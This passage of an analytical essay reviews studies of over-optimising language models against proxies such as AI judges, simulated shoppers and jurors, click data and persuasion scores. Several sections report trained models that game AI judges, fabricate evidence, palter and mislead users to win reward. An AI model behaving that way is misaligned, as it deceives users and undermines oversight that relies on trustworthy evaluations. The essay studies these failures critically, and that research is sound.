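All these experiments depend on an outside measure that the training has not corrupted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how such a measure can fail. They followed Gao's design but trained small AI judges to imitate a large one. When models were trained against judges that scored immediately, the large judge's scores eventually fell, as in the earlier experiments. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because models trained against them also scored very well with the large judge.

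When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to get high marks without doing what the user asked. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With it as judge, a small Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. The large judge and GPT-4.1 evidently both missed a problem that anyone would have noticed after reading a few of the "stories".

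### Habits in released models

Similar quirks can reach the public. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which OpenAI unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. The remaining third of mentions matter more because those users had not chosen the personality; a feedback loop in training had spread the habit beyond it.

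The general polish of AI prose is harder to search for than mentions of goblins. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by comparing base models with the same models after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to write what raters prefer. Both versions wrote continuations of about the same length from the same openings of human-written stories, essays, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts.

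The researchers measured how much each text overlapped with human writing. For each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five genres, human text overlapped most, base models' text less, and finished models' text least. The researchers also ran the texts through AI-text detectors. The most accurate detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts.

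Much of the recognisable style therefore arises in post-training. Differences in how the researchers prompted the two versions explain part of the gap, but in three pairs of models that received identical prompts, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher after post-training. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the example answers, safety rules and formatting conventions that developers introduce at the same stage. Testing copies of a model saved at several points during post-training could separate these effects, and would also provide evidence about Heilig's hypothesis that GPT-5 learned to please AI judges.

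Anand and colleagues then tried to remove the style. They averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote and subtracted the base model's average from the finished model's. During writing, they blocked activity along the direction of the difference. Pangram's detection rate dropped by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models, but by only about 6 in two others.

An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the quality of the results:

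| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from post-training (finished model over base model) | +1.69 | +2.82 |
| Loss from removing the style | −0.76 | −0.74 |

Removing the style thus erased a little under half of the gain in fluency and about a quarter of the gain in relevance. In a human check of 60 pairs, fluency fell by 0.50 and relevance did not fall. These averages may understate the loss, because the five models in the quality test included the two whose style had barely changed. Claude may also be biased toward the polish it was judging. Still, post-training made the texts more uniform and, according to the judge and the human check, better. The distinctive style seems to be partly tied to real improvements, so a low detection score would also be a poor target.

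### What readers would say along the way

Few studies have had human experts read a model's work at successive stages of training. Jia and colleagues' raters read only the output of finished models, and the rise and fall in Baldo and colleagues' fiction experiment was measured by an AI judge. Experts might place the peak earlier, since Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers objected to over-explaining that lay readers tended not to mention. They might place it later if the benchmark penalises quirks that don't harm a story.

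A study to find out could be inexpensive. With five saved copies of the model, 30 prompts and three experts per story, it would need 450 readings of short texts. The experts should first judge each story without knowing which copy wrote it. They should then read a batch from each copy together, because they could approve of every story individually without noticing that all of them had a galactic theme.

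## Training models to persuade

Persuasive text allows a more precise test than fiction, because researchers can train a model to win over an audience and then count its inaccurate claims. In most of the experiments below, quality means accuracy, and appeal means a purchase, a high rating or a change of opinion.

### Sales pitches for simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came close to recreating the seller who trains a model on shoppers' choices. They used descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote two one-paragraph sales pitches per product, with instructions to stay true to the description. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 different customers choosing between a model's two pitches. The customers' profiles described film characters,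 such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the pitch that most customers chose. "Text feedback" added training to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. GPT-4o then checked the test pitches for misrepresentation. Parallel experiments used campaign statements and social media posts.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the version that El and Zou presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats both figures. The full results for sales are less dramatic:

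| Model and training method | Gain in win rate (points) | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

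The "6.3%" is a gain in win rate. Total sales couldn't rise, because every simulated customer had to buy one of two products. The trained Llama won 56.26% of its contests against the untrained version, which is 6.26 points above an even split. That gain came from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback. The headline for elections combines results from different models as well as different training methods. Its 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama with text feedback, and its 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

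A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means about 27 flagged pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, averaged over three runs of the check. GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so there was no difference in two of the three runs. The number flagged in a new batch of pitches could easily differ by more than this through chance.

The check is also uncertain at such low rates. When human annotators tested it on 20 pitches, it flagged eight of the ten that contained misrepresentations and none of the other ten. Ten accurate pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would account for almost half of the flags on the untrained Llama's pitches.

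The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across both audiences, both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons. The clearest case was Llama with text feedback and the second audience. Flagged pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the lowest count after training was above the highest count before it. Populist language in campaign statements also rose in all eight comparisons. Each pair of comparisons shares an untrained baseline, so these results are weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations.

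The social media results differ between the models. With the film-character audience and text feedback, flagged disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though those posts also became more popular. "Disinformation" here means any figure that isn't in the source article, such as a bombing's death toll raised from 78 to 80, so a false claim without a number would not be flagged.

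El and Zou also tested the pitches on 38 people, who saw pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated result of 55.9%. The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the z-score would fall from 3.78 to about 2.3, which would still be reasonable evidence that people preferred the trained model's pitches.

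False claims can't explain much of that preference. At a rate of 2.6%, the check would flag about one of 49 pitches. In the simulated contests, even if every additional flagged pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Training must have improved the pitches' appeal mainly in other ways, perhaps through better phrasing or praise too vague to count as misrepresentation.

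One set of pitches, for a watch case, contains both vague praise and an invented detail. The untrained model's pitch didn't include the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it included soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description.

### An assistant that stops reporting what it knows

*Moloch's Bargain* found a small rise in falsehood after brief fine-tuning. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger one. Its title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

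In their main experiment, a shopper wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices of three items. An AI assistant had more information. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant knew that the cheapest item had the feature, in a third it knew that the item lacked it, and in a third it didn't know. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that targeted the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

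| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three cases were equally common, these rates show how much a shopper could rely on the assistant. Before training, about 73% of its positive claims concerned items known to have the feature, compared with only about 39% after training. Yet satisfaction rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's responses receiving the top rating, an increase of 48%.

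The model might have lost track of the facts, or it might have stopped reporting them. To separate these possibilities, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, *p*. They recorded its claim to the user as *y*, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

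where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to two jackets being waterproof and 0.1 to two others. If it recommends only the first two as waterproof, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls one of the others waterproof, the correlation drops to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42.

RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The trained model often claimed a feature was present even when its measured belief in the claim was low, so ignorance is not the main explanation. But a low index does not prove honesty. An assistant that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would depend entirely on its beliefs.

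Liang and colleagues also examined which misleading habits left shoppers with worse purchases. After RLHF, the most harmful was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A jacket's seller could palter by saying that a laboratory tested it in heavy rain, without adding that it leaked. Checking whether each sentence is true would not catch this. In a regression on the quality of shoppers' purchases, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. Flowery language with no content was not associated with a measurable loss.

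These habits are harder to count than false claims about a known feature. In a validation study, people barely agreed on which responses were misleading in these ways, although an AI judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. Training made the four habits 27% to 58% more frequent in the shopping scenarios, but only about 8% to 10% more frequent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings only after users have seen how their decisions turned out.

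### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made fabrication easier to count by giving the persuader a closed list of facts. They used historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, who was supposed to use only the evidence supplied and had three turns to convince a juror played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

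Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters moved a sceptical juror from 0.10 to about 0.59. After 100 training steps, it moved the juror to about 0.96, but it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. Nearly every case included a fabrication when the juror started out sceptical, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral.

Across 8,800 arguments, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and so were invented evidence and misrepresentation. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could favour whichever method the model found first.

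The trained prosecutor also became worse at recognising its own inventions when asked about them separately. Ignorance does not seem enough to explain its behaviour, though it at first looks more plausible here than it did for the shopping assistant. When Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, their use of misleading tactics hardly changed, so the ability to identify a false claim does not by itself stop a model from using it.

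A penalty discouraged misleading or coercive tactics. An AI auditor checked each case for 11 kinds of these tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind it found, so a tactic increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty cut the number of tactics by more than half, but it also limited the gain in persuasion to about a quarter. Without it, training had raised the 4-billion-parameter model's effect on the juror by three quarters and more than doubled that of an 8-billion-parameter model.

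Distortions of fact fell less than coercive tactics did, perhaps partly because the penalty counted each kind of tactic only once per case. After the first invented fact, further ones added no penalty. The reported improvement may also be too large, since the auditor that applied the penalties also measured the result. The same model also served as the juror. It could evidently detect many fabrications when instructed to look for them, yet arguments full of them had persuaded it when it was asked only for a verdict.

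### Simulated and real audiences

Real people might not have fallen for the same arguments as the simulated audiences. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things that simulated ones may not, and can punish a claim they recognise as false. Their results also changed with the simulation. Election disinformation rose by an average of 25% when the voters were film characters but by roughly zero when they were demographic profiles. The close match between simulated shoppers and human participants is encouraging, but that comparison covered one model and one task and measured only which pitch people preferred, so it doesn't show that the two groups react alike to a false claim.

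Researchers can test a simulated audience by giving it arguments whose effect on real people is already known. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) does this with ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. The researchers show models the same replies and look for properties of the arguments that make the models react differently from the posters. A developer who trains on simulated readers would need to repeat this kind of check, because training will reinforce arguments that persuade only the simulated readers.

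Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, avoided the problem by using people throughout. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers then compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

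The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Separately, they used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations.

An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together:

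| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that methods that made AI more persuasive also made it systematically less accurate. The first row is the cleanest evidence for over-optimisation, because only there did the system select replies by a persuasion score. Accuracy did fall, but only modestly. On the leading commercial models, the same selection method added only about 0.6 points of persuasion.

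The cause of the much larger loss of accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o is unclear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained them. The newer version may have become more persuasive and less accurate for unrelated reasons. Imitation made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the two goals don't always conflict.

Instructing models to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It produced an average shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It beat storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and a technique that begins by drawing out the listener's views. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other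 strategies.

### When more information is more substance

A preference for arguments full of facts looks healthier than a preference for ornate prose, because relevant facts are a good reason to change one's mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, participants who became less convinced of a conspiracy mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, though people don't always know what changed their minds.

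The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than accurate ones. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with a greater number of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling Llama to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive either. That test was weak, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but both results suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims.

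The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. A listener in one of these conversations therefore heard roughly 15 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one. The experiment measured opinions but not knowledge, so we can't tell whether that listener ended up better informed.

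Even when every claim is true, the number of facts a model gives for its position is weak evidence that the position is right. The researchers assigned each model its position in advance, and the issues were politically balanced, so a model could be equally informative for or against a policy. Selecting only true facts that favour one side is also very close to paltering. The number of claims is itself a proxy that a model can easily raise. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model with the same persuasion instructions made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

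Telling a model to provide facts may not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the instruction raised the estimated effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were not more persuasive. The feature most strongly associated with a change of opinion was a call to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, which gives the listener no new reason to agree. Chen and colleagues didn't assign these features at random, though, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded.

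A model probably loses less persuasiveness by being accurate when more true facts support its side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model was far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to give only accurate information. The Old Bailey prosecutor also lost much of its gain when it was penalised for invention, because it had only a short list of evidence to use. On an ordinary political issue, a model can usually find more true things to say, which may be why the Llama models could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

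## Evidence from advertising in use

The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment had to buy one of two products. Real people can ignore an advertisement, click on it without buying, or buy the product and send it back. Advertisers therefore work with a chain of measures, each of which is a proxy for the next:

| Measure | What it stands in for | How it could rise on its own |
|---|---|---|
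| Predicted appeal | Clicks | A model rewards wording that readers ignore |
| Clicks | Purchases | A vague promise attracts curious people who don't want the product |
| Purchases | Few returns and repeat custom | A false claim sells a rain jacket that buyers return after the first storm |
| Repeat custom | Trust in the brand | Customers stay only for the discounts |

The later measures are closer to what sellers and buyers want, but they take longer to collect and depend on many things besides the wording, such as price and delivery. Nearly all the public evidence on AI-written advertising concerns the first two measures.

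### Meta's model trained on clicks

Search engines were using reinforcement learning to write more attractive advertisements before the current generation of chatbots. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues) describes a system that Microsoft deployed in Bing. The most detailed public test is more recent and comes from Meta, which offers Facebook advertisers a language model that suggests variations on their text. The advertiser picks which ones to run.

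Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama for this tool. They used past tests in which many advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. From these tests they built about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text, with each advertisement shown at least 2,000 times on Facebook. They trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate, and it was right about 57% of the time on new pairs.

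That is not much better than a coin toss, but the click counts are noisy too. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.0% and another 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each, the better text will get more clicks only about 71% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore appear wrong on about 29% of such pairs.

The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model, which had already learned to imitate a curated set of advertisements, to maximise the average of

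$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \alpha \times \text{length}(y)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a text *y* based on the advertiser's original *x*. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third term subtracts a small amount for each token because the model tended to write too much.

As training continued, the reward score kept rising, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation. For release to advertisers, they chose a version from before the decline, using a small set of human preferences and a second reward model trained on different data.

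The field test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the model that only imitated good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% in relative terms, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

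Better wording may not explain the whole increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of advertisements, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign of satisfaction. Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so a larger choice of variations could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran. A seller who knows a jacket leaks can reject a line that calls it waterproof, but one who cares only about sales may keep it.

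#### What the extra clicks are worth

Jiang and colleagues say the real goal is purchases per impression (one showing of an advertisement), but they used clicks because purchase data are much noisier. A count of *n* rare, independent events has a relative error of about 1/√*n*. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 impressions produce about 60 clicks, with an error of 13%. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, the same impressions produce about one purchase, and it would take 100,000 impressions to measure purchases with the same 13% error.

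The two measures are linked by

$$\frac{\text{purchases}}{\text{impressions}} = \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{impressions}} \times \frac{\text{purchases}}{\text{clicks}}$$

AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, but the study has no data on purchases per click. If people who clicked were as likely to buy as before, purchases also rose by 6.7%. If the additional visitors bought nothing, purchases per click fell by about 6.3% and total purchases didn't change. If the new wording also put off serious buyers, total purchases fell. The paper describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on purchases per click.

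The test therefore does not show whether clicks failed as a proxy for purchases. It does show that predicted appeal remained a useful proxy for real clicks after a moderate amount of training, which is a success for a reward model that was right only 57% of the time.

#### Creativity and variety

Jiang and colleagues also mention a possible trade-off between performance and creativity, and a platform's need for varied advertisements to keep its users happy, but they measured neither. Aoki, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation*, studied variety in Japanese advertisements using a commercial model that predicts click-through rates. They made a language model's word choices more random and compared the results with human-written advertisements.

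At the most random setting, the five texts for each product had almost no wording in common. The click predictor scored them only slightly lower, at 96.3% of the human level, down from 98.1%. But many became unusable, as the share short enough for advertising platforms fell from 94% to 62%. Their similarity to the product information also dropped from 0.83 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An advertiser using the click predictor would therefore need separate checks for length and accuracy. The similarity score is only a rough check on accuracy, because changing "paid" to "free" alters just one word.

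### Headlines that learned to shock

Headlines show more directly what training on clicks does to wording. The website Upworthy, known for its emotional headlines, tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes training a language model on 32,487 of these tests with direct preference optimisation, which makes the winning text in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. Clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, a talk abstract on the same approach, the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

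One pair from the data suggests how this can happen. Two headlines about the death penalty got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and 26 clicks from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the second headline's 38% higher click-through rate to its framing. But two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such tests. With so much noise in each test, it may be easier for a model to learn a single word that winning headlines tend to share than to learn what makes a headline suit its article.

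The original tests also measured the appeal of "shocking" when the word was rare. A word that attracts attention when it appears in one headline out of 140 is unlikely to do so when it appears in almost half, so the old click data may no longer predict how readers will respond. The word "galactic" spread similarly through Baldo and colleagues' stories.

If quality means that a headline describes its article faithfully, a rise in clickbait phrases is a warning sign but not proof of failure, because some news really is shocking. Clickbait also may not always get more attention. Some controlled experiments have found that readers engage more with ordinary headlines, while studies that use automatic clickbait detectors have found the opposite.

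#### Keeping the clicks without the clickbait

*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) proposes giving the model tested reasons for a headline's success. A language model first suggests why one headline beat another, for example because it focused on a person or left a question open. The researchers then check these explanations against test data and use those that hold up to guide training. In Sudhir's results, the guided model kept a richer vocabulary than the one trained on clicks alone, and people preferred its headlines. It also did better on engagement with only a quarter of the tests. Appeal and restraint improved together, apparently because the explanations helped the model learn something more general than a list of successful words.

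*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses two models to steer the rewriting. One rewards features that make a headline engaging, and the other penalises clickbait. A language model produced the clickbait examples by rewriting real headlines with a fixed set of tactics, so the penalty may miss other tactics.

The problem is older than today's models. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a scorer to recognise sensational headlines and rewarded a writing model for high scores. Pursuing the score alone led to unnatural phrases. The researchers got better results by mixing that reward with ordinary training on existing headlines, after which people judged 60.8% of the outputs sensational. The researchers wanted sensational headlines, so they counted these as successes, though a newspaper editor might count them as failures.

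A publisher can also limit how much it relies on predicted clicks. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, found that models simply asked to pick the winner of an Upworthy test were right no more than 65% of the time, and even models trained for the task made mistakes. Their method treats a prediction as if it came from a limited number of earlier impressions. Suppose a model predicts a click-through rate of 2% and its prediction counts as 1,000 impressions. If the headline then gets 90 clicks from 9,000 real impressions, the combined estimate is (20 + 90)/10,000, or 1.1%. Data from real readers soon outweighs a wrong prediction, but the method still optimizes for clicks, so it doesn't correct any gap between clicks and later outcomes.

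### Rated quality and real clicks

The studies above used models to predict clicks, but advertisers also ask people, or AI judges, to rate advertisements before running them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) tested how such ratings relate to behaviour. In the study, 2,234 people created advertisements for a think tank's annual report, working with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Another 1,168 people rated the 11,024 advertisements on seven-point scales for text, image and how likely the rater was to click. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks.

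| One point higher on | Click-through rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality | +3.5% | −$0.07, not significant |
| Image quality | +0.8%, not significant | −$0.18, borderline |
| Likelihood of clicking | −1.8%, not significant | +$0.21, not significant |

The first two rows come from an analysis of text and image ratings together, and the third from one that added raters' predictions of whether they would click. Those predictions gave no useful information beyond the text and image ratings. They overlapped heavily with those ratings, so they could still be informative on their own.

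Text ratings and clicks rose together, but only slightly. At the average click-through rate of 0.14%, an extra point for text quality went with about five more clicks per 100,000 impressions. The rating also covered whether text was "present", and human pairs left more advertisements incomplete, so some of the relationship may come from missing text rather than differences in writing. According to the abstract, better images improved the cost per click, but that result was only borderline significant, and not even that once the analysis included the type of team.

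Ju and Aral also measured what readers did after clicking. Each extra point in the text quality rating was associated with about 5.5% more time spent viewing the report, but this association was no longer significant when they weighted every visit equally instead of every advertisement. Text quality did not predict how much of the report people viewed. The evidence that better-rated text attracted more interested readers is therefore encouraging but weak.

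People rated text from human–AI teams 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and images 0.14 points lower. They rated the two groups' advertisements equally likely to be clicked, and on X, clicks and cost did not differ significantly. GPT-4o mini, given the same questions, rated the human–AI teams higher on text and likelihood of clicking, and the same on images. Ju and Aral find this unsurprising because a closely related model had helped make the human–AI teams' advertisements.

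Real clicks did not reflect the AI judge's preference, which was only 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. The field results are compatible with anything from about 6% fewer clicks for human–AI teams to 4% more, so a small advantage is still possible. Ju and Aral don't report whether the AI's ratings of individual advertisements predicted their clicks or costs, which would be a more useful test of the judge than comparing team averages.

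### More clicks at what price?

On search engines, an advertisement's wording affects how often it appears as well as how often people click on it. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written advertisements about relevant products with generic templates for 10,000 search keywords at Amazon. The AI-written advertisements got 8% more clicks and 8% more impressions on mobile devices, and 9% more clicks and 12% more impressions on desktop computers.

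The abstract reports a click-through rate up to 9% higher, but the detailed results show no significant change in that rate on either kind of device. The 9% matches the increase in the number of clicks on desktop computers, and most of that gain seems to have come from the search engine showing the advertisements more often. The researchers had adopted a style that the search company recommended, with calls to action and the user's keyword in the text. In this market, an advertisement has to do well in a ranking system before any customer sees it, and the style that ranks best may not be the most informative.

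The cost per click fell by 0.35% on mobile, and the smaller fall on desktop was not significant. These savings are tiny, but the advertiser got more visitors without paying more for each. The conclusion also mentions better sales, though the table of test results has no sales figures.

Human reviewers accepted 97.2% of the 150,000 texts. Exaggerated claims accounted for about 14% of the rejections, or 0.4% of all the texts. A second check of a sample found that 3% of acceptances and 29% of rejections were mistakes. This suggests that about 5% of the texts were unacceptable, compared with the 2.8% that reviewers rejected.

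Amazon's researchers also built an automatic evaluator that combines fixed rules with an AI judge. It agreed with the human reviewers on 89.6% of texts, but an evaluator that approved everything would have agreed on 97.2%. It approved 55% of the texts that the reviewers had rejected, and most of the texts it rejected were acceptable to them. When nearly every text is good, high agreement is weak evidence that an evaluator works well, and a seller who generates millions of texts needs the evaluator mainly to catch the few bad ones.

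*Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* had a less favourable result on cost. Its system combined a specially adapted model with human input to maximise clicks. It beat both human-written advertisements and standard language models, but could also raise the cost per click. If a click costs $1 and one visitor in 50 buys a jacket, each sale costs $50 in advertising. If a new text raises the price per click to $1.10 and visitors are no more likely to buy, each sale costs $55, however many more people click. The seller may still want the extra sales, but profit will not necessarily rise with the click-through rate.

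### Winning over an audience

Some advertisements aim to change how people feel about a brand rather than get an immediate click, so their makers often rely on audience tests. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people two advertisements for a fictional phone, one made by people and one by AI. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI version. Its advantage was largest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and popularity (62.5%), but it had almost none for appeals to scarcity (51.5%), such as a limited-time offer.

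The sample was large, but the study used only four pairs of advertisements, and each participant saw one pair. One of the researchers had picked each AI version for its appeal from the outputs of three language models. Meguellati and colleagues regard the test as conservative because that researcher had no advertising experience. Even so, picking the best of several outputs gives the AI an advantage if the human versions weren't selected in a similar way.

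The phone in the study was fictional, so it had no expert endorsements or satisfied customers. AI did best at the two appeals that rely on these, and the seller of a real product would have to be able to support such claims. The study shows that AI can make these claims attractive, which is useful to both honest and dishonest sellers.

Meguellati and colleagues also asked participants which version they thought AI had made. Those who guessed wrong had chosen the AI version 71.5% of the time, while those who guessed right had chosen it 50.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that quality overcame the bias against AI, because 50.3% is above the human versions' overall share of 40.9%. But among participants who guessed right, the human versions' share was 49.7%, so the two were effectively tied. Participants also guessed after choosing, so some may have assumed that AI made whichever advertisement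 they liked less.

#### Coca-Cola's Christmas commercial

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released AI-generated versions of its 1995 commercial "Holidays Are Coming". Many viewers and artists called the new versions soulless and objected to the company replacing human work. Yet System1, a research firm that measures viewers' emotional reactions to advertisements, gave the AI-generated commercial 5.9 stars, the highest score on its scale.

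The company's defenders can argue that a test panel represents ordinary viewers better than people who complain online do. System1 also designs its score to predict a brand's long-term growth, not just immediate enjoyment. But the commercial borrowed images and music that audiences had loved for decades, so the score may be due more to the original than to the AI version. Many critics also objected to how Coca-Cola had made the film, which a viewer's emotional reaction to the images may not reflect. Haverals and Martin found with Queneau's stories that knowing who made a work can change how people judge it.

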